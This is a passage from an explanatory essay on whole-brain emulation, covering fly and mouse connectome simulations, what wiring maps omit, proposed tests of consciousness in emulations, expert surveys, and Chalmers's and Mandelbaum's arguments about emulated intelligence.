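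### Local loops in the fly's nerve cord

Eon's model left out the ventral nerve cord, which contains the neurons that move a fly's legs and does roughly the job of our spinal cord. In June 2026 an international group published a connectome of an adult female fly that covers both the brain and the nerve cord and traces how they connect to the body. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, compared earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's article *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

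The group simulated how signals spread through the wiring to estimate how much each neuron influences the others. The neurons that control a body part usually get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. For example, sensory cells in the throat have the most influence on the throat's motor neurons. Weaker long-range connections join these local loops into larger groups for walking, feeding or fleeing. The central brain seems to have only a light influence on these groups. Wilson finds it somewhat mysterious how the brain's cognitive regions can affect behaviour so much.

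If this picture is right, replacing the nerve cord with trained controllers removes many of the circuits that directly produce a fly's actions. An emulation would need to include them and give them realistic signals from muscles and skin. But the estimates of influence come from anatomy, so the objection based on Randi's worm experiments applies to them too. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who was not involved, says that researchers still need to test the loops by experiment, because anatomy may not always predict how neurons affect one another.

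### From a piece of rat cortex to a mouse's whole cortex

Nobody has the complete wiring of a mammal's brain, even a mouse's. The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Lausanne in 2005, tried to work around this by reconstructing brain tissue from samples and general rules. In a 2009 talk, Markram said that building a human brain was possible within ten years.

In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The researchers had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many neurons but had not traced the connections between them. Instead, a program packed copies of the neurons into a virtual block and placed about 37 million synapses where branches came close together, within limits set by experiments. When the team changed the simulated level of calcium, the block switched between synchronised and irregular activity,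 much as living tissue does. The model represented typical rat cortex rather than the cortex of a particular rat, and it had no body.

The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management, and the project then changed its leadership and priorities. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million. It had not simulated a human brain, but it had produced detailed brain atlases, neuromorphic computers and a shared research platform called EBRAINS.

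One of the sphinx's reviewers calls Blue Brain a failed mega-project and a warning that adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily deepen understanding. It is fair to say the project failed to deliver on its original promise. But it never tested whether a faithful copy of a mammal's wiring would behave like the original, because it had no such wiring to copy.

Computing power is now less of an obstacle than it was. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and researchers in Japan used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole mouse cortex. The model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Unlike the point neurons in the fly model, each neuron has many compartments with their own voltages and ion channels, which puts the model at level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list. The data came from the institute's collections on cell types and on the fibres between brain regions.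 Such data show roughly how strongly two regions are connected, but not which of its thousands of neighbours a neuron has synapses with, so the modellers had to use rules to fill in the individual connections.

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a detailed map of the wiring in about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers can therefore check a model of the tissue against what the same cells did in the living mouse, which the fly connectomes don't allow.

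The Fugaku simulation therefore shows that a computer can run a model of this size and detail, but not that the model thinks or perceives like a mouse. Filling in connections by rule may be a bigger problem in mammals than in flies. Mineault points out that wiring varies little between flies, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A simulated cortex whose wiring is right only on average might therefore resemble one that has never learned anything.

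### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome doesn't show the strength or speed of each synapse. Mineault points out that it also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its input, which an emulation has to reproduce. An emulation may also need to include processes that change the circuit while it is running.

One example is neuromodulators, chemicals (including many neuropeptides) that alter how neurons respond to other signals. In the small network of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, they can strengthen some connections and weaken others, so that the same wiring produces different rhythms at different times. Eon's team acknowledges that a real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry or aroused and whether it has recently mated. A model without such states can at best reproduce how the fly behaves in one of them.

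Glia may matter for a similar reason. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues studied young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming got them nowhere. The fish struggled, then gave up. Activity built up in their glia as the attempts failed, and the glia then triggered the fish to stop. When the researchers silenced these cells, the fish kept trying for longer. A connectome that included only neurons would leave out cells that help determine when the fish give up.

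Shiu's simulated fly brain also lacks plasticity, the way that activity changes synapses, so it can't learn that a certain smell comes before a shock, however many times it experiences both. To add plasticity, a modeller has to know the rules by which each kind of synapse changes, and a map of a dead brain doesn't contain them.

Nobody knows how accurate all these details have to be. Some of the best evidence comes from Eve Marder's laboratory, which has studied the crab's stomach circuit for decades. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and ion channels. Many very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

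The fly model's update rule shows how this can happen. Neuron B rests 7 mV below its threshold and spikes about 4 ms after neuron A delivers a drive of 55 mV. In a second version, B rests 14 mV below its threshold and A delivers 110 mV. B's voltage then rises twice as fast but has twice as far to go, so B spikes at the same moment. An experimenter who saw only these spikes couldn't tell the two versions apart. But if a hormone adds a steady drive of 8 mV, B starts firing without input from A in the first version and stays silent in the second.

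Real crabs differ from one another in these values and still digest their food, so an emulation presumably doesn't need every number to be exact. But a modeller who adjusts the unknown numbers until the output looks right may have found one of the many wrong combinations, and the error won't show until conditions change. Shiu and colleagues avoided most of this risk by fitting only one number. The worm results suggest that this approach has a drawback, because a model with few adjustable numbers can't make up for what the wiring diagram omits.

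Copying an individual's memories would be a further step. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories are held mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of their synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or how finely they would need to be measured. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory build a working emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

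Those two answers are consistent, because a brain's structure could hold all of a person's memories even if nobody could read them from it. The worm experiments bear mostly on the problem of reading the structure. They show that researchers who have the full wiring diagram of a very simple animal still can't work out from it what the neurons will do. No experiment on any animal has yet shown whether a better scan, one that also recorded receptors, peptides and the strength of each synapse, would be enough. The survey measures informed opinion on that question.

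## What could count as evidence that an emulation is conscious

An accurate emulation of a person would say that it was conscious, and it would describe a toothache much as the person would, because it would replicate whatever in the person's brain produces such descriptions. Functionalists and most of their opponents expect this. The main exception is Penrose, who expects a program to behave differently from a brain. McFadden, supporters of IIT and many biological naturalists think a program could produce the same words without the experience. We therefore can't use the emulation's testimony to decide between most of the views.

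Chandaria and colleagues measure the strength of a piece of evidence, which they call an indicator, by a likelihood ratio:

ratio = *P*(indicator present, if the system is conscious) / *P*(indicator present, if it is not)

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio. Suppose someone starts with even odds that an emulation is conscious. If a conscious emulation and an unconscious one would each complain of the toothache 99 times out of 100, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, and the complaint leaves the odds even.

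Brain scans have the same problem. As Klatzmann and Doerig explain, researchers link brain activity to experience by comparing conscious and unconscious cases, such as pictures people saw and ones they missed, or dreaming and dreamless sleep. Researchers tell these cases apart by what people say and do. A measure that works well in people has therefore been tested against their reports, and an emulation would give the same reports whether or not it had experiences.

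### What reports could still show

An emulation's reports of experience would be good evidence of how accurate the copy was. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes measuring fidelity by how closely an emulation's behaviour matches the original person's over a wide range of skills. Linssen and Koene point out that if the software missed some synapses while tracing a brain scan, the emulated person might have amnesia. Reports could reveal similar faults. If the original person saw an afterimage after looking at a lamp and the emulation didn't, its builders would know that they had left out something about vision. A functionalist would also conclude that the emulation's experience probably differed from the person's. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will work and leave aside the dispute about consciousness.

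How a system came to talk about experience also matters. A language model learned from human writing, so we would expect it to describe feelings fluently even if it had none. Chandaria and colleagues call an indicator confounded when a competing explanation, such as imitation, undermines it. Imitation would not explain the reports of an emulation built from measured cells and synapses if nobody had adjusted it to say the right things. The emulation would talk about experience for the same reasons as the original person, but whether experience is one of those reasons would remain an open question.

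A lack of reports of experience from an emulated fly or newborn baby isn't evidence for or against consciousness, because real flies and newborns can't talk. Chandaria and colleagues argue that an indicator nobody can measure in a system should have a likelihood ratio of 1, so that it counts neither for nor against consciousness. It would be more surprising if an emulated adult talked normally about everything except experience. The most likely explanation would be an error in the model. But if the emulation still didn't talk about experience as the builders corrected errors and added detail, that would support the idea that experience affects what people say through some process the program can't reproduce.

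The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed an AI Consciousness Test, in which developers keep a machine from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it understands ideas such as surviving the death of one's body or swapping bodies with someone else. An emulated adult couldn't take this test, because it would remember a lifetime of conversations about consciousness, but an emulated child brought up without them could. But if an ordinary child would arrive at these ideas unaided, an accurate copy of the child's brain would too, and most of the views predict that it would pass.

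### Lists of indicators

In their 2023 review, Butlin, Long and colleagues instead listed 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness and proposed looking for them inside AI systems. These include feedback between stages of processing and a global workspace, a limited-capacity store whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. Others include a way of telling reliable perceptions from noise, a model of the system's own attention, and learning from feedback in pursuit of goals. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness. In 2025 a largely overlapping group published a more general account of the method in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It treats such properties as indicators that raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious but don't settle the question.

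The 2023 list assumes that computational functionalism is true and that at least one of the theories behind the list is roughly correct. If both assumptions hold, a faithful emulation of a human brain would do very well on the list, because it would have every computational property of the brain. Checking it against the list would therefore add little to knowing that it was faithful. The list is more useful for incomplete emulations. For instance, researchers could check whether activity in a simulated mouse cortex included anything like a workspace.

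Farisco and colleagues prefer to start from brain mechanisms that experiments have already linked to human consciousness, and work out which hardware or algorithms could play the same part. They also want researchers to specify which kind or level of consciousness they are looking for, since human consciousness develops in stages. This approach makes the search less dependent on any one theory. But an emulation would contain simulated versions of all these mechanisms, so researchers would still have to decide whether those count as evidence of consciousness.

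Chandaria and colleagues make that decision an explicit part of the calculation. They sort 37 indicators into five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, and the organism's dealings with its surroundings. Each user gives every level a weight, which is the probability that this is the level consciousness depends on. The overall probability is then

*P*(conscious) = sum over the five levels of (weight of the level × probability that the system meets that level's conditions)

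Suppose someone is sure that an emulated person without a body meets the conditions for behaviour and computation but fails the other three. (This simplifies the model, in which evidence at one level also affects the others.) The table shows how much the result depends on the weights.

| Weights | Probability that the emulation is conscious |
|---|---|
| 20% on each level | 40% |
| 40% each on behaviour and computation, the rest shared equally | 80% |
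| 40% each on the organism and its surroundings, the rest shared equally | 13% |

All three people agree on every fact about the emulation but disagree about which of those facts matter, and examining the emulation further would not change that.

### Joining a device to a living brain

Some researchers have hoped to avoid choosing a theory by having a conscious person try out the hardware. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider proposes a chip test, in which surgeons put a chip in place of a part of someone's brain that supports consciousness, then ask the person whether anything is missing. If the person reports losing some experience, such as part of the visual field, the chip has failed. One failure might only mean that the chip was badly designed, but Schneider would take years of failed attempts as a sign that chips of that kind can't support consciousness.

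Udell and Schwitzgebel argued in 2021 that both of Schneider's tests have an "audience problem". The people who need such a test are those who suspect that a machine could behave like a conscious being without being one. For the same reason, they should suspect that a patient with a chip could report normal experience without having it. If the chip sends its neighbours the same signals as the tissue it replaced, the patient will say that nothing has changed, as Joe does in Chalmers's thought experiment. Udell and Schwitzgebel still regard the tests as progress, because they could reasonably persuade people with some intermediate views, such as those who think that any loss of experience would affect what the patient said.

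The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing one hemisphere of a person's brain with an artificial one, connected to the living hemisphere through the fibres that normally join the two. His proposal builds on operations in which surgeons cut these fibres. Each hemisphere mainly receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and after the operation a patient often can't name an object shown only to the right hemisphere, because the left usually controls speech. If a person with an artificial hemisphere had a single visual experience covering both sides, Watanabe would conclude that the device was conscious and that its experience had joined the person's own.

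The test assumes that the living hemisphere couldn't produce the experience of both sides by itself. Watanabe argues that the fibres between the hemispheres carry too little visual detail for that. But the reports would come from the whole system, so if the device sent the same signals as the missing hemisphere, the person would say that the view was complete whether or not the device contributed any experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel's criticism of Schneider applies here too.

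Watanabe could reply that the people who took the test would know the answer from their own experience, even if nobody else did. This is the best argument for his proposal, since no other test offers anyone such first-hand knowledge. But it has the weakness that Block identified in the story of Joe. The same signals would produce the belief "I can see both sides" whether or not the person really saw both sides, so someone who thinks that beliefs about experience can go badly wrong after such an operation has no reason to trust it.

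A positive result for one machine might also not apply to others. Supporters of IIT could accept that a neuromorphic hemisphere had passed the test and still deny that an ordinary computer running the same model would be conscious.

### Measuring the response to a pulse

Doctors face a practical version of the report problem with patients who are awake but don't respond. In 2013 Casali, Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which doesn't require the patient to do anything. The idea behind it, which comes from IIT, is that a conscious brain should be both unified and varied. The measurement works like this:

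1. A magnetic coil on the scalp delivers a brief pulse to one part of the cortex, and the experimenters repeat this many times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the average response, and a computer estimates where in the cortex it occurs.
3. The computer makes a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever activity clearly differs from the level before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else.
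4. A compression algorithm counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. The computer adjusts this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

The counting in step 4 is similar to what happens when a computer compresses a file. The sequence 0101010101010101 needs only three patterns: 0, then 1, then a repetition of what came before. The less regular 0001101001000101 needs six. The adjusted score is

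PCI = *c* × log₂(*L*) / (*L* × *H*)

Here *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *H* is the entropy of the entries, which is 1 when half of them are 1s and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. Suppose a grid has 30,000 entries and a fifth of them are 1s, so that *H* is 0.72. The PCI is about 0.48 if the grid needs 700 patterns and about 0.21 if it needs 300.

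In deep sleep, the pulse tends to produce a simple wave that stays local or looks much the same everywhere, so the score is low. In a waking brain, regions respond differently and at different times, so the score is higher.

In 2016 Casarotto and colleagues looked for a PCI cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, either at the time or after waking. A PCI of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. They then tested patients who couldn't communicate. PCI was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show none. Some of those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it.

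This is impressive evidence about human brains. To apply the index to an emulation, an experimenter must first decide whether to disturb the simulated neurons or the computer's circuits. If the simulated neurons receive a simulated pulse, an accurate emulation of a waking brain should score above 0.31 because it reproduces the brain's responses, which is also why it should say it is conscious. A supporter of IIT would want to disturb the circuits instead, but nobody has established a cut-off for them. Chandaria and colleagues warn that a likelihood ratio estimated in people doesn't automatically apply to systems with a very different body or organisation.

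Models much simpler than an emulation already show complex responses of this kind. In 2023 Goldman and colleagues published a simulation of the human brain that represents each region by the average activity of its neurons and connects the regions according to a map of their fibres. It contains no individual neurons, which puts it at level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list. A simulated pulse produced a widespread and complex response when the model was in its waking state and a simpler one when it was in its sleeping state, as happens in people.

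Few researchers would call this model conscious. It has no body, perceives nothing and can't remember or decide anything. Functionalists can say that it lacks most of the brain's organisation, and supporters of IIT can say that the computer has the wrong causal structure. Either explanation implies that a high PCI in a simulation isn't enough for consciousness, even if it is a reliable sign in a patient. A patient's brain is of a kind known to support consciousness, and PCI helps to show whether it is in a state that allows it. With an emulation, it is in doubt whether the system can support consciousness at all.

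### The Cogitate experiment

Knowing which theory of human consciousness was right would help us choose among these tests. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large experiment that tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). According to GNWT, people become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information to many areas, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. IIT's supporters expect the main complex to lie towards the back of the cortex.

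*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as a failure, before the final analysis. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants watched for a few particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team used functional MRI to measure blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, and measured magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102. The remaining 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

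| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from GNWT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | Mostly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the direction a face was turned was mostly detectable only at the back |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Brief prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but there was generally no prefrontal burst when it disappeared |
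| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | There was no lasting synchrony at the back, but frontal and early visual areas synchronised |

In the patients with electrodes, a program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, for about as long as the picture was visible. It was about 70% accurate using prefrontal activity, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

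Each theory therefore got some predictions right and an important one wrong. Scientific American called the result "effectively a draw". Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing prefrontal burst because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. GNWT's supporters have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates.

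We can learn little about emulations from the experiment because it tested where and when conscious activity occurs in a human brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the theories' central claims, about integrated information and a global workspace, are hard to test directly. A theorist could give up the predicted location and keep the central claim. But the central claims are what matter for emulations, since a computer has no front or back of the cortex except in the model.

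Even a clear win for either theory wouldn't have settled whether an emulation could be conscious. If all of IIT's predictions had come true, an accurate emulation of a participant would have shown the same lasting synchrony among its simulated brain areas, but IIT's supporters would still have denied that it was conscious. A win for GNWT would have encouraged people who expect emulations to be conscious, because software can have a workspace. But the experiment only compared states of living brains, so it couldn't have shown that a workspace is enough without living tissue.

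### Is the virtual fly conscious?

The virtual flies built by Eon's team and by Minnick and colleagues are among the closest things to an embodied emulation so far. Whether they could be conscious depends first on whether living flies are, since a copy of an unconscious animal would presumably be unconscious too. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their model to a living fly, the result was 0.913, but they invented the inputs to illustrate the method, so the number isn't a finding. The table assumes that living flies have experiences.

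| View | Is the virtual fly conscious? | Reason | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | There is no good reason to think so | It doesn't reproduce a fly's functional organisation | A much more accurate model, on any suitable machine |
| Biological naturalism | No | Neither the program nor the computer is alive | A machine that is itself alive |
| IIT | No, apart from trivial experiences in parts of the computer | The computer's circuits don't affect one another as a fly's neurons do | The same network built from physical circuits with the right feedback |
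| Non-computable physics (Penrose) | No | The program is an algorithm | Hardware that uses the relevant quantum process |
| Electromagnetic fields (McFadden) | No | The model has no real field that binds its activity together | Hardware whose parts influence one another through such a field |

The answer is least certain for functionalists. The virtual fly has uniform neurons and fixed synapses, so it falls well short of a functional duplicate. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't cover it unless the missing details don't matter for consciousness, which no functionalist has shown. The feedback connections in the fly's brain model count in its favour on Butlin and colleagues' list, but the model can't learn from feedback in pursuit of a goal.

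The other verdicts are firmer because they don't depend on how good the model is. Chandaria and colleagues give two reasons why a language model fails at the levels of causal structure and the living organism: the computer's physical organisation differs from that of the algorithm it runs, and nothing is at stake for the system. Both reasons apply equally to the virtual fly, whose virtual meal doesn't keep any part of the computer running.

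Thompson and Cosmelli argue that experience requires a body whose condition and movements constantly shape the brain's activity. Eon's virtual fly senses a virtual world and acts in it, but its body exchanges only a few signals with its brain, so having that body may not make the fly a better candidate for consciousness on their view.

None of the views therefore supports calling the virtual fly conscious, but that would change with a much better model. If someone added the missing chemistry, learning and nerve-cord circuits and ran the program on the same computer, functionalists would have to take its experiences seriously, though the other four views still wouldn't support calling it conscious.

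### What experts think

When PhilPapers surveyed philosophers in 2020, one question was "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)", in the wording given by PhilPapers' *Survey questions*. The survey had 1,785 respondents, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, or 23% of those invited, though many of them saw only some of the questions. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports the proportions who accepted, or leaned towards accepting, that some members of each group are conscious:

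| Group | Conscious |
|---|---|
| Cats | 89% |
| Fish | 65% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| Future AI systems | 39% |
| Current AI systems (in 2020) | 3% |

Before the survey, 59 people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the figure for future AI would be about 53% (Pablo, 2019, *PhilPapers survey mini-series*).

Another question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to the same blog, 54% of respondents chose death and 27% chose survival. Someone who chose death might believe that the emulation would be a conscious copy but a different person, so the 54% doesn't show how many respondents thought an emulation would be unconscious. The survey didn't ask directly whether a brain emulation would be conscious.

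*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a smaller survey, conducted in February and March 2025, of 67 people. It defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. For each type of system, they estimated how likely it was that some systems "could, in principle, have subjective experiences". They also estimated which type would be the first digital mind to exist.

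| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations, such as whole brain emulations | 88% | 15% |
| Other systems, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

The 88% is the probability that at least some possible brain simulation could be conscious, so a respondent could give a high figure while doubting that most emulations would be. Respondents gave largely familiar reasons, including the gradual replacement argument for the possibility and a possible need for living material against it. One participant realised while answering that they had mostly thought of machine learning when asked earlier whether digital minds were possible at all, and that considering emulations should raise their estimate.

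The figure for brain simulations coming first is low for practical reasons. Respondents pointed out that machine learning systems already exist and are developing quickly, while emulation still lacks the scanning technology and computing power it needs.

These numbers are higher than the philosophers' 39%, but the questions and respondents differed. PhilPapers invited philosophers in general, while Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important.

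## Whether an emulated brain would be intelligent, conscious or not

Intelligence is easier to check than consciousness because it shows in what a system does. If an emulated engineer finds a flaw in a bridge design, others can confirm the flaw without knowing whether the engineer is conscious. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses brain emulation to argue that machines will one day match human intelligence, and the argument doesn't depend on their being conscious.

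### The emulation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

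In premise 1, a machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Chalmers points out that every organ other than the brain seems to be one. He supports premise 2 by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as one likes, and can therefore emulate any machine. But this shows only that emulation is possible in principle, since nobody may ever be able to simulate every molecule in a brain. In practice, premise 2 holds only if a less detailed simulation is enough.

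Premise 3 is close to true by definition. Chalmers counts a simulation as an emulation only if it models the brain's internal processes well enough to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves. A model that copied a brain's wiring but behaved nothing like it would therefore be a failure to achieve the emulation described in premise 2, as the worm models have been so far, rather than a counterexample to premise 3.

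Searle and Block would object that a system could behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence, for this argument, as only behaviour and dispositions to behave. His conclusion is therefore about what the machine can do. He thinks this conclusion matters because a system that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

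The conclusion is slightly weaker than a prediction of AGI. An emulated accountant would count as AI in Chalmers's sense, but no single person can do the full range of mental work that people do. AGI would require an emulation that could learn other jobs, or emulations of people with many different skills.

Some critics reject premise 2, including Penrose, who believes that brains do something no algorithm can. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains depend on a special quantum process, engineers might build a machine that uses the same process. This reply preserves the conclusion that there will be AI, but not the idea of emulating a brain in software.

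### Could an emulation lose ability along with experience?

The Alignment Forum's summary of the argument, by joaolkf (2012), in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, suggests that the most debated premise is that an emulation could be conscious or that consciousness isn't fundamental to human intelligence. But an emulation could be intelligent even if both parts of that premise were false. Let X be whatever a conscious brain has and an emulation lacks, such as a living metabolism, an electromagnetic field or something non-physical. There are three possibilities:

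- **X makes no difference to when neurons fire.** The emulation then sends the same commands to the hands and mouth as the brain would, so it can solve the same problems without X.
- **X changes when neurons fire, and a program can calculate the change.** The emulation needs an extra term in its update rule, like the one for the brain's electric field. With that term it behaves normally, although it still lacks X itself.
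- **X changes when neurons fire, and no program can calculate the change.** The emulation then goes wrong in ways that observers can see, provided the changes are large enough to affect what a person says and does.

Leaving out X would make the emulation less capable only in the third case. Even if consciousness is essential to how people think, as in the second case, a program could still reproduce its effects.

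Chalmers discusses a version of the third case. Some dualists believe that consciousness is non-physical and acts on the brain's neurons. If nobody could emulate this effect, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for other forms of dualism, finds little evidence for this one. He adds that even if consciousness does affect behaviour, there is little reason to think its role can't be emulated, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

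Shores suggests testing such questions by trying to emulate brains. For instance, if digital emulations kept failing, the reason might be that brains need continuous signals or contain randomness too wild to copy.

The table applies this reasoning to an adult's brain emulated on an ordinary digital computer, assuming that the program includes every influence on the neurons' firing that a program can calculate.

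| View | Conscious? | As intelligent as the original person? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes, if the computer really carries out the brain's computation | Yes |
| Biological naturalism | No | Yes, unless living cells process information in a way that no program can match |
| IIT | No, apart from trivial experiences in parts of the computer | Yes, because behaviour doesn't depend on the computer's Φ |
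| Electromagnetic fields (McFadden) | No | Yes, if the program calculates the field's effects |
| Non-computable physics (Penrose) | No | No, at least for work that requires understanding |
| Dualism in which a non-physical mind moves neurons | Unclear, because nobody knows whether such a mind would accompany the copy | Only if a program can imitate the mind's effects |

People who disagree completely about whether the emulation feels anything can therefore agree that it could do a person's job.

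### An educated adult or an average brain

These conclusions are about a copy of one particular adult's brain. An accurate copy includes what that person has learned, such as a language, arithmetic and a profession, to the extent that the brain stores these in features the scan records. Projects like Blue Brain instead aim to simulate a typical brain, and an average of many people's brains may not contain anything that any of those people had learned.

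The fly model shows why. In that model, neuron B fires if a spike reaches it through 200 synapses from one neuron, but not through 100. Suppose that neuron A responds to a smell, neuron C responds to a sound, and B triggers a flinch. One animal has learned to fear the smell, so A has 200 synapses onto B and C has none. Another has learned to fear the sound, so C has 200 and A has none. In the average of the two, A and C each have 100 synapses onto B. The average animal flinches only when the smell and the sound come together, which neither real animal learned to do.

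A brain built this way might still have the general layout that lets a baby learn. But its builders would have to raise and educate it, and its synapses would have to change by the right rules. An emulated adult would need those rules too. With fixed synapses, she could still speak and do sums, but she would probably forget each conversation soon after it ended. She might get by with written notes, as people with severe amnesia do, but she couldn't master a new trade.

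An emulation also needs something to perceive and some way to act. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum considers this a small obstacle, arguing in *Everything and More* (2022) that anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely supply it with inputs, outputs and a few objects to interact with. That seems right for an emulation that mostly needs to read and write. The task is larger if the brain also depends on chemical signals from the body, as Mandelbaum's main objection to emulation suggests.

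### Mandelbaum's objections

Mandelbaum thinks that enthusiasts for emulation underestimate what a wiring diagram leaves out, including hormones and neuromodulators such as dopamine. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or prone to hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists must accept that the organisation that matters lies below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. Emulation would then require much more data and lose much of its appeal as a short cut.

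This is a good objection to copying only the connectome. But Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap already allowed for emulating the brain in finer detail, which needs more data but not necessarily more insight into how the brain thinks.

Mandelbaum's second objection is about motivation. It starts from the supposition that feelings require living tissue, so an emulation has none:

1. To want something seems to involve feeling a certain way.
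2. So an emulation without feelings wants nothing.
3. A system that wants nothing does nothing by itself, unless someone designs a goal for it.
4. Beliefs are partly defined by the way they combine with desires to produce action, so the emulation may have no beliefs either.

The result would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control. Mandelbaum adds that evidence against a cherished belief hurts, and that some philosophers consider this hurt part of believing something.

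The weak point is step 3. When a person wants coffee and reaches for the cup, neurons move the arm. If an emulation reproduces the activity of those neurons, it will reach for the cup too, and an emulated engineer will check the bridge. The work gets done even if the emulation feels nothing and we therefore decline to call this "wanting". Nobody has to design a goal, because the emulation has copied the person's goals. Step 3 would hold only if the feeling changed the neurons' activity in a way that no program could calculate. It is more plausible for a crude emulation. A model that left out dopamine might well sit idle, but the cause would be the missing chemistry rather than the missing feeling.

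Mandelbaum takes seriously the view that feelings require living tissue, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He notes that two of the main theories of consciousness, the workspace theory and the higher-order theory, are compatible with an emulated brain being conscious. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain has a thought about it. He takes the biological view seriously partly because of an experiment that Block relies on. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue picks out one row after the letters have vanished, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters, more than they could hold in mind and report.

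Even if he is right, this isn't evidence that an emulation would be less intelligent. To do well when a cue appears, the emulation must briefly keep information about all twelve letters. It would give the same answers whether or not it experienced the letters.

### Artificial networks with real wiring

Engineers have begun to test whether a brain's wiring is a good design for a program that learns. They use a connectome as the layout of an artificial network, then train the network, or a part added to it, on a task. Because much of what these networks can do comes from training, they are not emulations and are closer to the average brain that still needs an education.

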